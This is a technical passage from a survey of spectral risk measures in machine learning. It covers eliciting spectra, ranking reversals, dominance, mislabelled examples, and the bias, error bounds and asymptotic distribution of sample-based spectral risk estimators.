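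*Consistent Modeling of Risk Averse Behavior with Spectral Risk Measures* (Wächter and Mazzoni, 2010) shows that a risk-averse person who satisfies Yaari's axioms ranks prospects by a spectral risk, and that every spectrum represents one such person. In principle, one can therefore find a person's spectrum by asking them questions. Suppose a model has loss 1 on a share u of cases and 0 on the others. Its spectral risk is g(u), so one can ask a decision-maker what constant loss would be equally bad. For u = 0.1, an answer of 0.19 fits the extremile of order 2, and an answer of 1 fits CVaR at level 0.9. Answers for several values of u trace out g, and the slope of g gives the spectrum.

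Rank-dependent utility combines both transformations, applying one function to the outcomes and another to the probabilities. Spectral training with squared error already has this form, because squaring is a convex transformation of the absolute error and the spectrum then weights the result by rank. Switching from absolute to squared error and also adopting a steep spectrum therefore penalises large errors twice.

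Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, tried to derive spectra from utility functions and concluded that the results could be unsuitable for risk management. They turned the exponential utility −e^(−kx) into the spectrum proportional to e^(−k(1−t)), which is the exponential spectrum with ρ = k. For power utility with parameter γ they used s(t) = γ(1 − t)^(γ−1) when γ is below 1, and γt^(γ−1), the extremile's spectrum, when it is above 1. They did not claim that these choices were unique. Brandtner (2016), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, a reply to the paper, lists three objections that it raised:

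- The risk can fall when the user's risk aversion rises.
- The measures become insensitive to volatility as their parameters approach certain limits.
- The exponential spectrum implies constant absolute risk aversion, whereas evidence about real people favours constant relative risk aversion.

Brandtner attributes the objections to misinterpretations. The strongest form of the first objection is that adding a constant to every loss could reverse the sign of the risk's derivative with respect to k or γ. Wächter and Mazzoni refute this by noting that every spectrum integrates to 1, so the constant adds the same amount to the risk at every parameter value and drops out of the derivative.

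The risk never falls as ρ rises in the exponential family or as r rises in the extremile family. Van Beesten proves that one smooth spectrum gives at least as high a risk as another for every loss if its ratio s′(t)/s(t) is at least as high at every level. This ratio is ρ for the exponential spectrum and (r − 1)/t for the extremile, so it increases with the parameter in both families.

The spectrum for γ below 1 does behave differently, since its ratio is (1 − γ)/(1 − t), which falls as γ rises. Wächter and Mazzoni conclude that a higher γ in this range means less risk aversion. They also question a curve in which the risk first rises with γ and then falls. For losses uniform between 0 and 1, the exact risk is 1/(1 + γ), or 0.909 at γ = 0.1, but Dowd and colleagues report 0.514. A numerical error probably explains the gap. At γ = 0.1 the spectrum has 40% of its weight above level 0.9999,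 which is the last of the 10,000 slices used in the calculation, and leaving out that slice gives about 0.51.

The second objection is weak, because a person with no risk aversion should be indifferent to volatility. The third is stronger if the aim is to reproduce a particular utility function, which a spectral risk generally can't do. For example, Wächter and Mazzoni show that the insurance premium implied by exponential utility is not even coherent.

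A higher parameter raises every model's risk but need not make a given improvement more valuable. Brandtner, in *Decision making with Conditional Value-at-Risk and spectral risk measures*, finds that a person's willingness to pay for insurance can fall as the risk parameter rises. Something similar can happen with model A from the first section. Its two largest losses are 1.8 and 5.0, and cutting the 1.8 to 0.9 lowers its CVaR by 0.45 at level 0.8 but not at all at level 0.9.

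### Easy cases can reverse a ranking

A serious objection to spectral risks is that they can violate the independence axiom. Suppose model C has a loss of 3 on every case, while model D has a loss of 5 on 40% of cases and zero on the rest. Under CVaR at level 0.5, C scores 3 and D scores 0.4 × 5/0.5 = 4, so C is better. If we add an equal number of easy cases on which both models have zero loss, C has a loss of 3 on half of the cases, and its CVaR is still 3. D has a loss of 5 on a fifth of the cases, and its CVaR falls to 0.2 × 5/0.5 = 2. D is now better, although both models have the same loss on every added case.

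The reversal happens because the worst half of the diluted population is exactly the original cases, so CVaR at level 0.5 becomes their ordinary mean. A smooth spectrum doesn't prevent the reversal. Under the extremile of order 2, C and D score 3 and 3.2 before the dilution and 2.25 and 1.8 after it. Expected squared loss cannot reverse in this way because the dilution halves it for both, from 9 to 4.5 for C and from 10 to 5 for D.

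This matters in practice because the number of easy examples in a dataset often depends on arbitrary choices about how to collect it. It also creates an inconsistency over time. A hospital that uses CVaR at level 0.5 might buy model D for all its patients, then install a filter that recognises the easy cases, and find that C now scores better on the same criterion for the remaining patients.

One reply is that the reversal is correct under the subgroup reading. Before the dilution, a group that made up half of the population could consist of only the worse half of the hard cases, but afterwards such a group is twice as large. To protect a group of the original size, the learner has to raise the level to 0.75, which returns the scores to 3 and 4. This reply is good if the learner chose the level to match a group, but much weaker if the level was a round number.

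Another reply is that people violate independence too. In Allais's example, many people prefer one million for certain to a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Both options include an 89% chance of one million. If that shared 89% chance instead yields nothing, many people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. These choices violate the sure-thing principle, which says that a shared outcome should not affect the preference. Chew and Wakker weaken the principle so that it applies only to options that rank the possible states in the same order, and rank-dependent theories can then accommodate Allais's example.

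The evidence for this weaker principle is mixed. Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994), in *Comonotonic Independence*, tested it on a wider range of choices and found, contrary to their expectation, that it described people no better than full independence. I doubt this evidence matters much here, since the fact that people are often inconsistent is not a reason to build their inconsistency into a training objective.

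A better reply is that expected utility has drawbacks too. Like the entropic risk, it can rank models differently when the units of the loss change. EconPort notes that the dual theory removes some anomalies of expected utility but creates others that are their exact reverse. For a fixed population and spectrum, a spectral risk ranks models completely and consistently, so the objection applies mainly to comparisons across datasets with different shares of easy cases.

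### Improvement under every spectrum

A learner can sometimes compare two models without choosing a spectrum. If every quantile of one model's loss is no higher than the same quantile of the other's, the first model has first-order stochastic dominance, with lower losses preferred, and its risk is no higher under any spectrum. The weaker condition that its CVaR is no higher at every level is also enough, because every spectral risk is an average of CVaRs.

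Model B from the first section beats model A in this way. The two have the same mean loss, but the mean of B's k largest losses is lower for every k from 1 to 9, so every spectrum other than the constant one gives B a lower risk. B doesn't dominate at every quantile, because its lowest losses are higher than A's.

The weaker condition is second-order dominance, called the increasing convex order when applied to losses. *(U,V)-Ordering and a Duality Theorem for Risk Aversion and Lorenz-type Orderings* describes its two equivalent forms, and *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that spectral risks preserve this order.

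The duality in the 2011 paper on (U,V)-orderings is between utilities and quantiles. For losses, it means that one model's CVaR is no higher than another's at every level exactly when the expected value of every non-decreasing convex function of its loss is no higher. Spectral risks and expected utility therefore agree about every pair of models that this order ranks. Adding easy cases can't reverse such a ranking, because it changes both models' expectations in the same way. The ranking of C and D can reverse because D has the lower mean and C has the lower maximum.

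*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses dominance as a training constraint, though for fine-tuning language models rather than supervised learning. One model scores how helpful a response is, another scores its cost in harm, and training maximises helpfulness while limiting the cost. The earlier Safe RLHF method limited the average cost. The new constraint compares the quantiles of the cost with those of a reference model. It adds up the gaps at the levels where the new model is better, weighted by a chosen w(t), and requires a total of at least κ. The reduction in spectral risk equals this total minus the corresponding total over the levels where the new model is worse, so the constraint guarantees a reduction of κ only if the second total is zero. With equal weights, both totals are 0.42 when model A replaces model B, so the change would satisfy a threshold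 of 0.4 while leaving the mean unchanged and raising the largest loss from 1.4 to 5.0.

Chittepu and colleagues report that the second total typically approaches zero during training. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model separately with each of seven weightings. Their cost model classified 93% of responses as safe under Safe RLHF, and between 88% (VaR) and 97% (CVaR) under the new constraint. The model trained with the CVaR weighting had a lower CVaR of cost than the Safe RLHF model but a higher average cost, so which model was better depended on the weighting used to compare them.

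### Mislabelled examples

All of these justifications assume that a large loss is a real failure of the model. It can also be a mistake in the data. Suppose that a classifier can tell two classes apart perfectly, but annotators gave the wrong label to a random 5% of the training examples. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the true class on every example. The cross-entropy is −ln p on the correctly labelled examples and −ln(1 − p) on the others. As long as p is above 0.5, the mislabelled examples are the worst 5% and get a share g(0.05) of the weight. The objective is then

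−(1 − g(0.05)) ln p − g(0.05) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 1 − g(0.05).

Under the mean, the mislabelled examples have 5% of the weight and the best p is 0.95. Under CVaR at level 0.5 they have 10% and the best p is 0.90. Under the extremile of order 10 they have 40% and the best p is 0.60. Under CVaR at level 0.9 they have 50% and the best p is 0.5, so the trained model's output contains no information about the class. This happens even though the model could have separated the classes perfectly and only one label in twenty is wrong.

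For this reason, some researchers use weightings that decrease for the largest losses, such as trimmed means. In the example above, discarding the worst 5% of losses removes exactly the mislabeled examples. *Uniform Convergence of Rank-weighted Learning* (Khim, Leqi and colleagues, 2020) proves guarantees for weightings of bounded variation, whose total movement up and down is finite. This condition allows a weighting to decrease. Such a weighting loses convexity, which is why Mehta and colleagues regard trimming the upper tail as unrepresentative of practice.

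Trimming also discards real failures. If model A's loss of 5.0 came from a correctly labelled member of the minority, a trimmed objective would ignore that person. The rank of a loss doesn't show whether the label is wrong, so the learner needs outside information, for example from people rechecking the labels of a sample of the highest-loss examples. If most of those labels are wrong, correcting them or removing the examples deals with the problem and keeps the objective convex. If most are right, these are the examples that a spectral risk is meant to emphasise.

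## Estimating the spectral risk of a fixed model from a sample

Once the learner has chosen a spectrum s, every model has a definite spectral risk R. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody knows the model's loss distribution F. The standard estimate applies the spectrum to a sample of losses instead:

1. Run the model on n fresh examples and record the n losses.
2. Sort them into ℓ₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ ℓ₍ₙ₎.
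3. Compute the weights σᵢ as before, by integrating s from (i − 1)/n to i/n.
4. Add up σ₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + σₙℓ₍ₙ₎.

The result is the plug-in estimator, written R̂ below.

The examples in step 1 must not have been used to fit the model. All the results in this section treat the losses as independent draws from F, and training breaks this assumption by adjusting the model to lower its losses on the training examples. A network that has memorised its training set has a loss near zero on every training example, so R̂ computed on those examples is near zero under every spectrum, however badly the network does on new data. Choosing the best of many models on one validation set causes a milder form of this problem, and guarantees for that case have to cover all the candidate models at once.

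With fresh data, R̂ converges to R with probability 1 as n grows if the spectrum is bounded and the loss has a finite mean. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (2025) studies when weighted sums of order statistics converge to a spectral risk in this way. It also proves that a risk measure with a consistent sequence of coherent estimators must be coherent.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

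The bias is easiest to see for CVaR in its form as an optimised certainty equivalent, the smallest value, over all numbers z, of

z + E[max(L − z, 0)]/(1 − q).

*Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* uses this formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, for computation. For a fixed z, the expression being minimized contains only an ordinary expectation, so its sample version is unbiased. The plug-in CVaR, however, is the minimum of the sample version over z, and the minimizing z varies from sample to sample. The average of these minima is at most the minimum of the averages, which is the true CVaR. Every spectral risk is a weighted average of CVaRs, so for every spectrum R̂ is either unbiased or too low on average.

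The same formula shows that a spectral risk is concave in the distribution, since an expectation is linear in the distribution and a minimum of linear functions is concave. This is consistent with the earlier result that it is convex in the loss, which concerns averaging two losses example by example. That averaging gives a risk no higher than the average of the two risks, while pooling two populations gives a risk no lower than the average of theirs. For example, if one population always has loss 0 and another always has loss 1, their CVaRs at level 0.5 average 0.5, but the CVaR of an equal mixture is 1.

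For losses uniform between 0 and 1, the CVaR at level 0.5 is 0.75. With two sampled losses, the plug-in estimate is the larger one, whose expected value is 0.667. The expected estimate rises to 0.727 with ten losses and 0.7475 with 100. For any even sample size n, it is below the true value by 1/(4(n + 1)).

*Fundamentals of non-parametric statistical inference for integrated quantiles* (Gribkova, Wang and Zitikis, 2025) gives an exact identity that explains the size of the bias. Let Fₙ be the empirical distribution function. The error of the plug-in CVaR, multiplied by 1 − q, is the integral of F(x) − Fₙ(x) over all x above the true quantile Q(q), minus a nonnegative remainder. The integral averages to zero because Fₙ(x) is unbiased at every x, so the whole bias comes from the remainder. The remainder is the area between Fₙ and the horizontal line at height q, from the sample quantile to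 the true one.

If the loss has a density f near Q(q), this area is roughly a triangle with height |Fₙ(Q(q)) − q| and a base 1/f times as long. Averaging over samples gives a bias of about −q/(2nf). For the uniform losses this is −0.25/n, consistent with the exact figure. The bias is larger at high levels, where the density is low. For exponential losses with mean 1 and n = 100, the plug-in CVaR at level 0.99 is the largest loss, which averages 5.19, while the true value is 5.61.

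At moderate levels, the bias matters little for one model and one large sample, because it shrinks like 1/n while the random error shrinks like 1/√n. For 100 losses drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the estimate of the CVaR at level 0.5 is too low by 0.0025 on average, and its standard deviation is about 0.032. Averaging estimates from many small samples doesn't remove the bias, which is a problem for training on minibatches. For example, the mean of a thousand estimates from ten losses each is about 0.727, while the true CVaR is 0.75.

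The bias can be removed for extremiles of integer order. The plug-in extremile of order 2 is the average of the larger loss over all pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself. These self-pairs are 1/n of all pairs, and their average is the mean loss, so the bias is exactly −(R − E[L])/n. Averaging only over pairs of distinct examples removes the bias and gives the i-th smallest loss the weight 2(i − 1)/(n(n − 1)). This raises the estimate for model A from 1.598 to 1.664. Acerbi's grid rule gives the same weights for this spectrum.

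No such correction exists for CVaR or the exponential spectrum. Suppose the loss is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so that the spectral risk is g(p), where g is the distortion function. The expected value of any estimator that uses n losses is then a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so an unbiased estimator can exist only if g is a polynomial. CVaR's g has a kink and the exponential spectrum's g is an exponential function, so neither is a polynomial. *Estimation, Sensitivity Analysis, and Optimization of Distortion Risk Measures via Simulation* (Cao, Hu and Hu, 2026) proves a more general version, in which the estimator may also use the true quantiles at finitely many levels. In that case g has to be piecewise polynomial, which is true for CVaR but not for the exponential spectrum.

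### Bounding the error by an area

Most error bounds for R̂ start from one inequality. Let Qₙ be the quantile function of the sample. The error is the integral of s(t)[Qₙ(t) − Q(t)], and s(t) is never larger than the peak weight ‖s‖∞, so

|R̂ − R| ≤ ‖s‖∞ × ∫ |Qₙ(t) − Q(t)| dt.

The integral on the right is the area between the graphs of two quantile functions. Swapping the axes turns them into the graphs of two distribution functions and leaves the area unchanged. Hence

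|R̂ − R| ≤ ‖s‖∞ × ∫ |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| dx.

This area is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The inequality depends on the spectrum only through its peak weight and on the sample only through this area.

The largest vertical gap between Fₙ and F, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, cannot replace the area between them. Moving 1% of the probability from a loss of 5 to a loss of 5,000 creates a gap of only 0.01, but it raises the mean by almost 50, which is also the area. Bounds based on the largest gap therefore need losses with a known maximum.

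The inequality is tight in the worst case. For CVaR at level q, the two sides are equal if the sample quantiles are exactly right below q and too low everywhere above it. The inequality is usually looser because real errors are more mixed and the bound counts errors below q, which don't affect CVaR. For the uniform losses and CVaR at level 0.5, the right-hand side averages about 0.63/√n for large n, and the error averages about 0.26/√n. If the peak weight is infinite, as for the spectrum −ln(1 − t), the inequality gives no bound.

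### The typical size of the error

Mehta and colleagues turn the inequality into a bound on the root-mean-square error. At each x, the number of losses at or below x has a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability F(x). The root-mean-square gap between Fₙ(x) and F(x) is therefore √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n). The root-mean-square of an integral is at most the integral of the root-mean-square values, so the error of R̂ is at most

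(‖s‖∞/√n) × ∫ √(F(x)(1 − F(x))) dx.

This integral is finite if E|L|^p is finite for some p above 2. Write M for (E|L|^p)^(1/p). By Markov's inequality, |L| exceeds x with probability at most (M/x)^p. Using this for x above M, and the trivial bound of 1 below it, limits the integral over positive x to M × p/(p − 2), and the same holds for negative x. The result is

root-mean-square error ≤ 2‖s‖∞ × p/(p − 2) × M/√n.

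For example, CVaR at level 0.8 has a peak weight of 5. If E[L⁴] = 1, the bound with p = 4 is 2 × 5 × 2 × 1/√n = 20/√n, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1 once n reaches 40,000.

Half of the bound comes from negative losses. Squared error and cross-entropy are never negative, so for them F(x) is zero below 0, the factor of 2 disappears, and the required sample size falls to 10,000 losses. Well-behaved losses can need far fewer. For example, exponentially distributed losses with E[L⁴] = 1 have a CVaR at level 0.8 of about 1.18, and the large-sample formula below gives a standard deviation of 1.36/√n, so about 180 losses would be enough.

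The factor p/(p − 2) grows without limit as p approaches 2, so the bound is weak for losses with finite moments only up to an order slightly above 2. The next section covers truncated and robust estimators, which address that case.

### The probability of a large error

A bound on the mean square also limits the probability of a large error, through Chebyshev's inequality, but that limit falls only in proportion to 1/n. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove that it falls exponentially if the tail of the loss is light enough. They assume that E[exp(γ|L|^β)] is finite for some γ > 0 and β > 1. Bounded and normally distributed losses satisfy this with β = 2. For any error ε up to ‖s‖∞, they show that

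P(|R̂ − R| > ε) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ n ε²/‖s‖∞²).

For larger errors, the exponent contains (ε/‖s‖∞)^β instead of the square. The proof combines the area inequality with an existing theorem on how fast the 1-Wasserstein distance shrinks. The constants depend on the tail of the loss but not on the spectrum, so raising the peak weight from 2 to 10 multiplies the sample size needed for the same guarantee by 25.

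Their bound for exponential-type tails is exp(−c₁n(ε/‖s‖∞ − c₂/√n)²), for every ε above c₂‖s‖∞/√n. As stated, it fails for very large errors. For example, if the spectral risk is the mean, the loss is exponential with mean 1 and the sample is a single draw, the draw exceeds the mean by more than ε with probability e^(−1−ε). For large enough ε, this is larger than any bound whose exponent grows like ε². The statement needs an upper limit on ε or, as in Bernstein's inequality for the mean, an exponent that grows only linearly for large errors.

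Prashanth and Bhat don't give values for the constants, but say they are probably conservative. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) gives a version with explicit constants. It covers sub-Gaussian losses, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and applies only to errors above 512τ‖s‖∞/√n. For standard normal losses and CVaR at level 0.8, it covers an error of 0.1 only if n exceeds 655 million, and reaching 95% confidence takes about 780 million losses. The normal approximation below suggests that about 900 are enough. Bounds of this type show how the required sample grows with the peak weight, but they aren't useful for choosing a sample size or for computing upper confidence limits, which need other methods.

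### The limiting normal distribution

For large samples the error of R̂ is approximately normal, as it is for an ordinary average. To first order,

R̂ − R ≈ −∫ s(F(x)) [Fₙ(x) − F(x)] dx.

The right-hand side is an average over the sample. Let h be a function whose slope at x is s(F(x)). The approximation then equals the sample mean of h(L) minus its expected value, and the central limit theorem applies. So √n(R̂ − R) converges to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

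V = Var(h(L)) = ∬ s(F(x)) s(F(y)) [F(min(x, y)) − F(x)F(y)] dx dy.

For the mean, h(x) = x and V is the variance of the loss. For CVaR, h(x) = max(x − Q(q), 0)/(1 − q), so V = Var(max(L, Q(q)))/(1 − q)².

V also shows how the peak weight K affects precision in a typical case rather than the worst case. For CVaR on exponential losses with mean 1, V = (1 + q)/(1 − q) = 2K − 1, so the standard error grows roughly like √K, whereas the bound from the area inequality grows like K. For any non-negative loss with E[L⁴] = 1, Hölder's inequality gives √V ≤ K^(3/4). At K = 5 the right-hand side is 3.3, a third of the corresponding constant in the mean-square bound.

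Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate V by replacing F with Fₙ in the double integral, and use the estimate to limit how toxic a language model's responses are. For CVaR, this simplifies to the sample variance of max(ℓᵢ, Qₙ(q)) divided by (1 − q)². On model A's ten losses, the standard error is 0.47 for the mean, 0.91 for the CVaR of 1.76 at level 0.5, and 2.05 for the CVaR of 3.4 at level 0.8. Ten losses are too few for a normal approximation, but the figures show how quickly precision falls as the weight moves into the tail.

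Chen and colleagues also give a double sum over ranks that they wrongly present as an equivalent formula for the variance, and their algorithm uses it. The sum omits the gaps between neighbouring order statistics, so it doesn't depend on the losses. Doubling every loss should quadruple the estimated variance but leaves it unchanged. The sum is approximately right only for losses spread evenly between 0 and 1.

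In the classical proofs of normality, stricter conditions on the spectrum allow weaker conditions on F, and vice versa. *Functions of Order Statistics* (Shorack, 1972) proves one theorem that requires smooth weights but lets F have jumps, and another that allows general weights but restricts F. *Linear Functions of Order Statistics with Smooth Weight Functions* (Stigler, 1974) covers both discrete and continuous losses. It requires a finite variance and a bounded weight function that may jump only at levels where the quantile function doesn't. *A Berry-Esseen Theorem for Linear Combinations of Order Statistics* (Helmers, 1981) shows that the error of the normal approximation is of order 1/√n if the weights are smooth and the loss has a finite third moment.

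CVaR's spectrum jumps at q, so Stigler's condition requires the quantile function to be continuous at q. Gribkova and colleagues show that continuity is enough there, whereas many earlier proofs also assumed a density. They also extend the results to certain kinds of dependent data.

Without continuity at q, the limiting distribution need not be normal. Suppose a classifier is wrong on exactly 20% of cases, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and we estimate CVaR at level 0.8. The true value is 1. The estimate is the sample error rate divided by 0.2, capped at 1, so it can be too low but never too high. With 100 examples it averages about 0.92. The bias shrinks only like 1/√n, as slowly as the random error. In a moderate sample, the estimate behaves in much the same way when the error rate is 19% or 21%.

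Mehta and colleagues object that several of the classical conditions don't suit machine learning. Some proofs require a spectrum without jumps or steep slopes, which excludes CVaR and some extremiles. Others require a quantile function with a bounded slope, which excludes unbounded losses. Their bound on the mean-square error needs only a bounded spectrum and a finite moment of order above 2, but it doesn't give the error's distribution.

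### Estimators other than the plug-in

*Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures* (Pandey, Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) approximates the integral of s(t)Q(t) with the trapezoid rule. It cuts the levels from 0 to 1 into m equal slices, multiplies the spectrum by the sample quantile at both ends of each slice, and averages the two products. This adds an approximation error that the plug-in estimator doesn't have, because its weights integrate the spectrum exactly. For the extremile of order 2 on model A's losses, the trapezoid rule gives 1.198 with ten slices and 1.594 with 1,000, while the plug-in value is 1.598.

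Their main theorem needs a continuous loss that never exceeds some B, a density of at least 1/δ everywhere in its range, and a spectrum whose value and slope are bounded by C₁ and C₂. Let K₁ be at least BC₂ + δC₁. With at least K₁/(2ε) slices,

P(|error| > ε) ≤ (2K₁/ε) exp(−n c ε²/(2C₁²)).

A second version assumes more smoothness and needs only about 1/√ε slices. The density assumption is strong because it forces all losses into an interval of length at most δ. The constant c depends on the density near each quantile on the grid, so someone who has only the sample doesn't know it. Prashanth and Bhat, two of the three authors, later described these assumptions as more stringent than those of their own Wasserstein bound. Bounds derived through quantiles can have better constants, as Tan and colleagues point out, but those constants depend on features of the unknown distribution.

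The simulations in the same paper use the exponential spectrum with ρ = 5, 1,000 slices and 10,000 draws. The table compares some of their results with exact values calculated from the definition, because the paper's "true" values are off by up to half a percent. The last column is √(V/n) from the normal approximation.

| Loss distribution | Exact risk | Reported estimate | Reported standard error | √(V/n) |
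|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 5 | 11.01 | 11.02 | 1.21 | 0.12 |
| Exponential, mean 100 | 220.3 | 221.39 | 2.47 | 2.45 |
| Uniform, −1,000 to 1,000 | 613.6 | 612.65 | 4.91 | 4.95 |

The estimates are within about half a percent of the exact values. The first standard error probably has a misplaced decimal point. The two exponential distributions differ only by a factor of 20, so their standard errors should differ by the same factor, and 2.47/20 is 0.12. The normal approximation predicts the other two standard errors well. The paper finds that 150 slices do as well as 500, but it reports no comparison with the plug-in estimator.

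Pandey and colleagues also estimated the risk of delays on five routes through a simulated road network in Chennai, with 1,000 cars per route. Route 4 had the lowest mean delay, 266.85, but Route 2 had the lowest spectral risk, 361.81 against 378.68 for Route 4. An algorithm that searched for the best route using only 1,000 drives in total, dropping the worst remaining route after each round, picked Route 2 with probability 0.91. The same method could compare a few fixed models when labels are expensive.

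A kernel estimator smooths the sample before applying the spectrum. It can do this by replacing each observed loss with a narrow distribution centred on it, which is equivalent to adding a little random noise with mean zero. Such noise can't lower the CVaR at any level, so smoothing can't lower the estimate, and this counteracts the plug-in estimator's downward bias. For 100 uniform losses and CVaR at level 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 would roughly cancel the bias. More noise would make the estimate too high, so the bandwidth, which sets the amount of noise, needs to be chosen well. Kernel estimators of spectral risks can be strongly consistent and asymptotically normal, like the plug-in estimator. In simulations with several spectra, one kernel estimator outperformed every other estimator its developers tried.

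Cao and colleagues instead assume that a simulator can produce as many new losses as needed. Their method never stores or sorts a large sample. For the extremile of order 10, each iteration draws ten losses and uses the largest to update a running average. For CVaR, the method also tracks the threshold, raising its current guess by a small step times q when a new loss exceeds the guess and otherwise lowering it by the same step times 1 − q.

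The root-mean-square error of the risk estimate after k iterations falls at a rate that can be made arbitrarily close to k^(−1/2). For the gradient of the risk with respect to the model's parameters, the rate is close to k^(−1/3). These results assume, among other things, a continuous loss with a positive density and a finite second moment, and a piecewise polynomial g. For other spectra, such as the exponential, the method replaces g with a polynomial approximation. The approximation error does not shrink as k grows, but a higher-degree polynomial reduces it.

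With a fixed dataset, this approach wastes information because it uses each loss in only one group. For uniform losses, the average of the largest loss in separate groups of ten has a variance 75% higher than that of the plug-in extremile from the same data. For the extremile of order 2, the variance is 25% higher. The plug-in estimator is therefore better for a stored test set, and the running average is better when new losses are easy to generate or arrive in a stream.

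| Estimator | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Bounded spectrum, finite mean | Converges to R with probability 1 |
| Plug-in (Mehta and colleagues) | Bounded spectrum, finite moment of order p > 2 | Root-mean-square error at most 2‖s‖∞ × p/(p − 2) × M/√n |
| Plug-in (Prashanth and Bhat) | Bounded spectrum, E[exp(γ\|L\|^β)] finite for some β > 1 | Probability of an error above ε falls exponentially in nε²/‖s‖∞² for ε up to ‖s‖∞, with unspecified constants |
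| Plug-in (Stigler) | Finite variance, bounded spectrum that jumps only where the quantile function is continuous | Approximately normal error with variance V/n |
| Distinct pairs | Extremile of order 2, finite mean | No bias at any n |
| Trapezoid rule (Pandey and colleagues) | Bounded loss with density bounded below, spectrum with bounded slope | Exponentially small probability of a large error, with a constant that depends on the unknown density |
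| Kernel | Depend on the kernel, the bandwidth and F | Converges to R with probability 1 and has an approximately normal error |
| Running average (Cao and colleagues) | Unlimited new draws, positive density, finite second moment, piecewise polynomial g | Root-mean-square error close to order k^(−1/2) after k iterations |

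## Estimating it when large losses are rare or unbounded

With 50 losses, the worst 1% of the sample is half a loss, so the plug-in estimate of CVaR at level 0.99 is the largest loss. For any continuous distribution, this CVaR averages only the losses above the 0.99-quantile, and about 60% of samples of this size contain no such loss.

At level 0.99 with 10,000 losses, the CVaR estimate is the mean of the largest 100. Whether that is enough depends on the tail of the loss distribution. The large-sample standard deviations in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (Bartl and Eckstein, 2024) imply a standard error of 1.7% of the true CVaR for standard normal losses, 2.5% for exponential losses and 5.4% for standard lognormal losses. A Pareto loss with tail index a exceeds x with probability x^(−a) for x above 1. At a = 2 its variance is infinite, and so is the large-sample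 standard deviation of the estimate.

The usual losses in supervised learning are unbounded, but their tails differ. Cross-entropy exceeds x when the model gives the correct class a probability below e^(−x). If the share of examples where that probability is below ε shrinks like a power of ε, the loss has an exponential tail and all its moments are finite. Squared error can have a heavier tail because squaring halves the tail index. If a regression on insurance claims has errors with tail index 3, the squared errors have tail index 1.5, so their mean is finite but their variance is infinite.

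### Signs that an estimate rests on a few losses

The effective number of losses in the weighted average is 1/(σ₁² + … + σₙ²), where the σ's are the weights on the sorted losses. It is n for the mean and, when n(1 − q) is a whole number, n(1 − q) for CVaR at level q. For 10,000 losses, it is about 7,500 under the extremile of order 2, 1,900 under the extremile of order 10 and 100 under CVaR at level 0.99. It doesn't depend on the values of the losses, so a learner can compute it before labelling any test data.

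The share of the estimate that comes from the largest loss depends on the sizes of the losses. For model A, the largest loss, 5.0, makes up 50% of the mean, 59% of the extremile of order 2 and 74% of CVaR at level 0.8. In larger samples the share should be small. For CVaR at level 0.99 with 10,000 losses, it is typically about 2% if the losses are exponential and 5% to 7% if they are Pareto with a = 2.2. A share of 30% would mean that one more example of the same kind could change the estimate a lot.

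Resampling is a third check. The learner draws n losses from the sample with replacement, recomputes the estimate, repeats this a thousand times and looks at the spread. A wide spread reliably signals a problem, but a narrow one can be misleading. With 50 losses and CVaR at level 0.99, for example, the estimate is the largest loss. 64% of resamples contain that loss and so reproduce the estimate exactly, and no resample can exceed it.

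### How heavy a tail each guarantee allows

The table lists what holds for the plug-in estimator when the spectrum is bounded and the losses are non-negative.

| Finite quantity | Consequence |
|---|---|
| E[L] | The spectral risk is finite and the estimate converges to it |
| E[L^(1+λ)], λ between 0 and 1 | The average error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−λ/(1+λ)) |
| E[L²] | The typical error shrinks like 1/√n, if the spectrum jumps only where the quantile function is continuous |
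| E[L^p], p above 2 | The mean-square bound of Mehta and colleagues applies |
| E[exp(γL)], γ above 0 | The probability of a fixed error falls exponentially in n |

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study the second row for CVaR. The area inequality from the previous section gives the same rate for every bounded spectrum. If M is the value of E[L^(1+λ)], the average error is at most

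2(1/λ + 1/(1 − λ)) × ‖s‖∞ × M^(1/(1+λ)) × n^(−λ/(1+λ)).

Halving the error takes four times as many losses when the variance is finite, eight times as many at λ = 0.5 and 32 times as many at λ = 0.25.

No estimator can improve on this rate in general. Suppose one model always has loss 0, while another has loss B = (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)) with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. The second model satisfies the moment condition with equality. About 37% of its samples of size n contain only zeros, and on those samples any estimator gives both models the same value. But their CVaRs at level q differ by B/(n(1 − q)) = M^(1/(1+λ)) n^(−λ/(1+λ))/(1 − q), so the estimate must be off by at least half that difference for one of the models.

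These rates describe typical errors, but the plug-in estimator does badly on the probability of very large ones. One loss of size x adds about x/(n(1 − q)) to the estimated CVaR, so a single loss above n(1 − q)ε makes the estimate too high by about ε or more. For Pareto losses, the probability that a sample contains such a loss is about n × (n(1 − q)ε)^(−a), which falls only like n^(1−a). Bartl and Eckstein prove a lower bound of this order for every a above 2. They also simulated a million samples of 3,250 Pareto losses with a = 2.2. At level 0.9, the true CVaR is 5.22, and the worst estimate was 98.98. The formula gives a probability of about 1% for an error above 1, and they observed such errors in 1.36% of samples.

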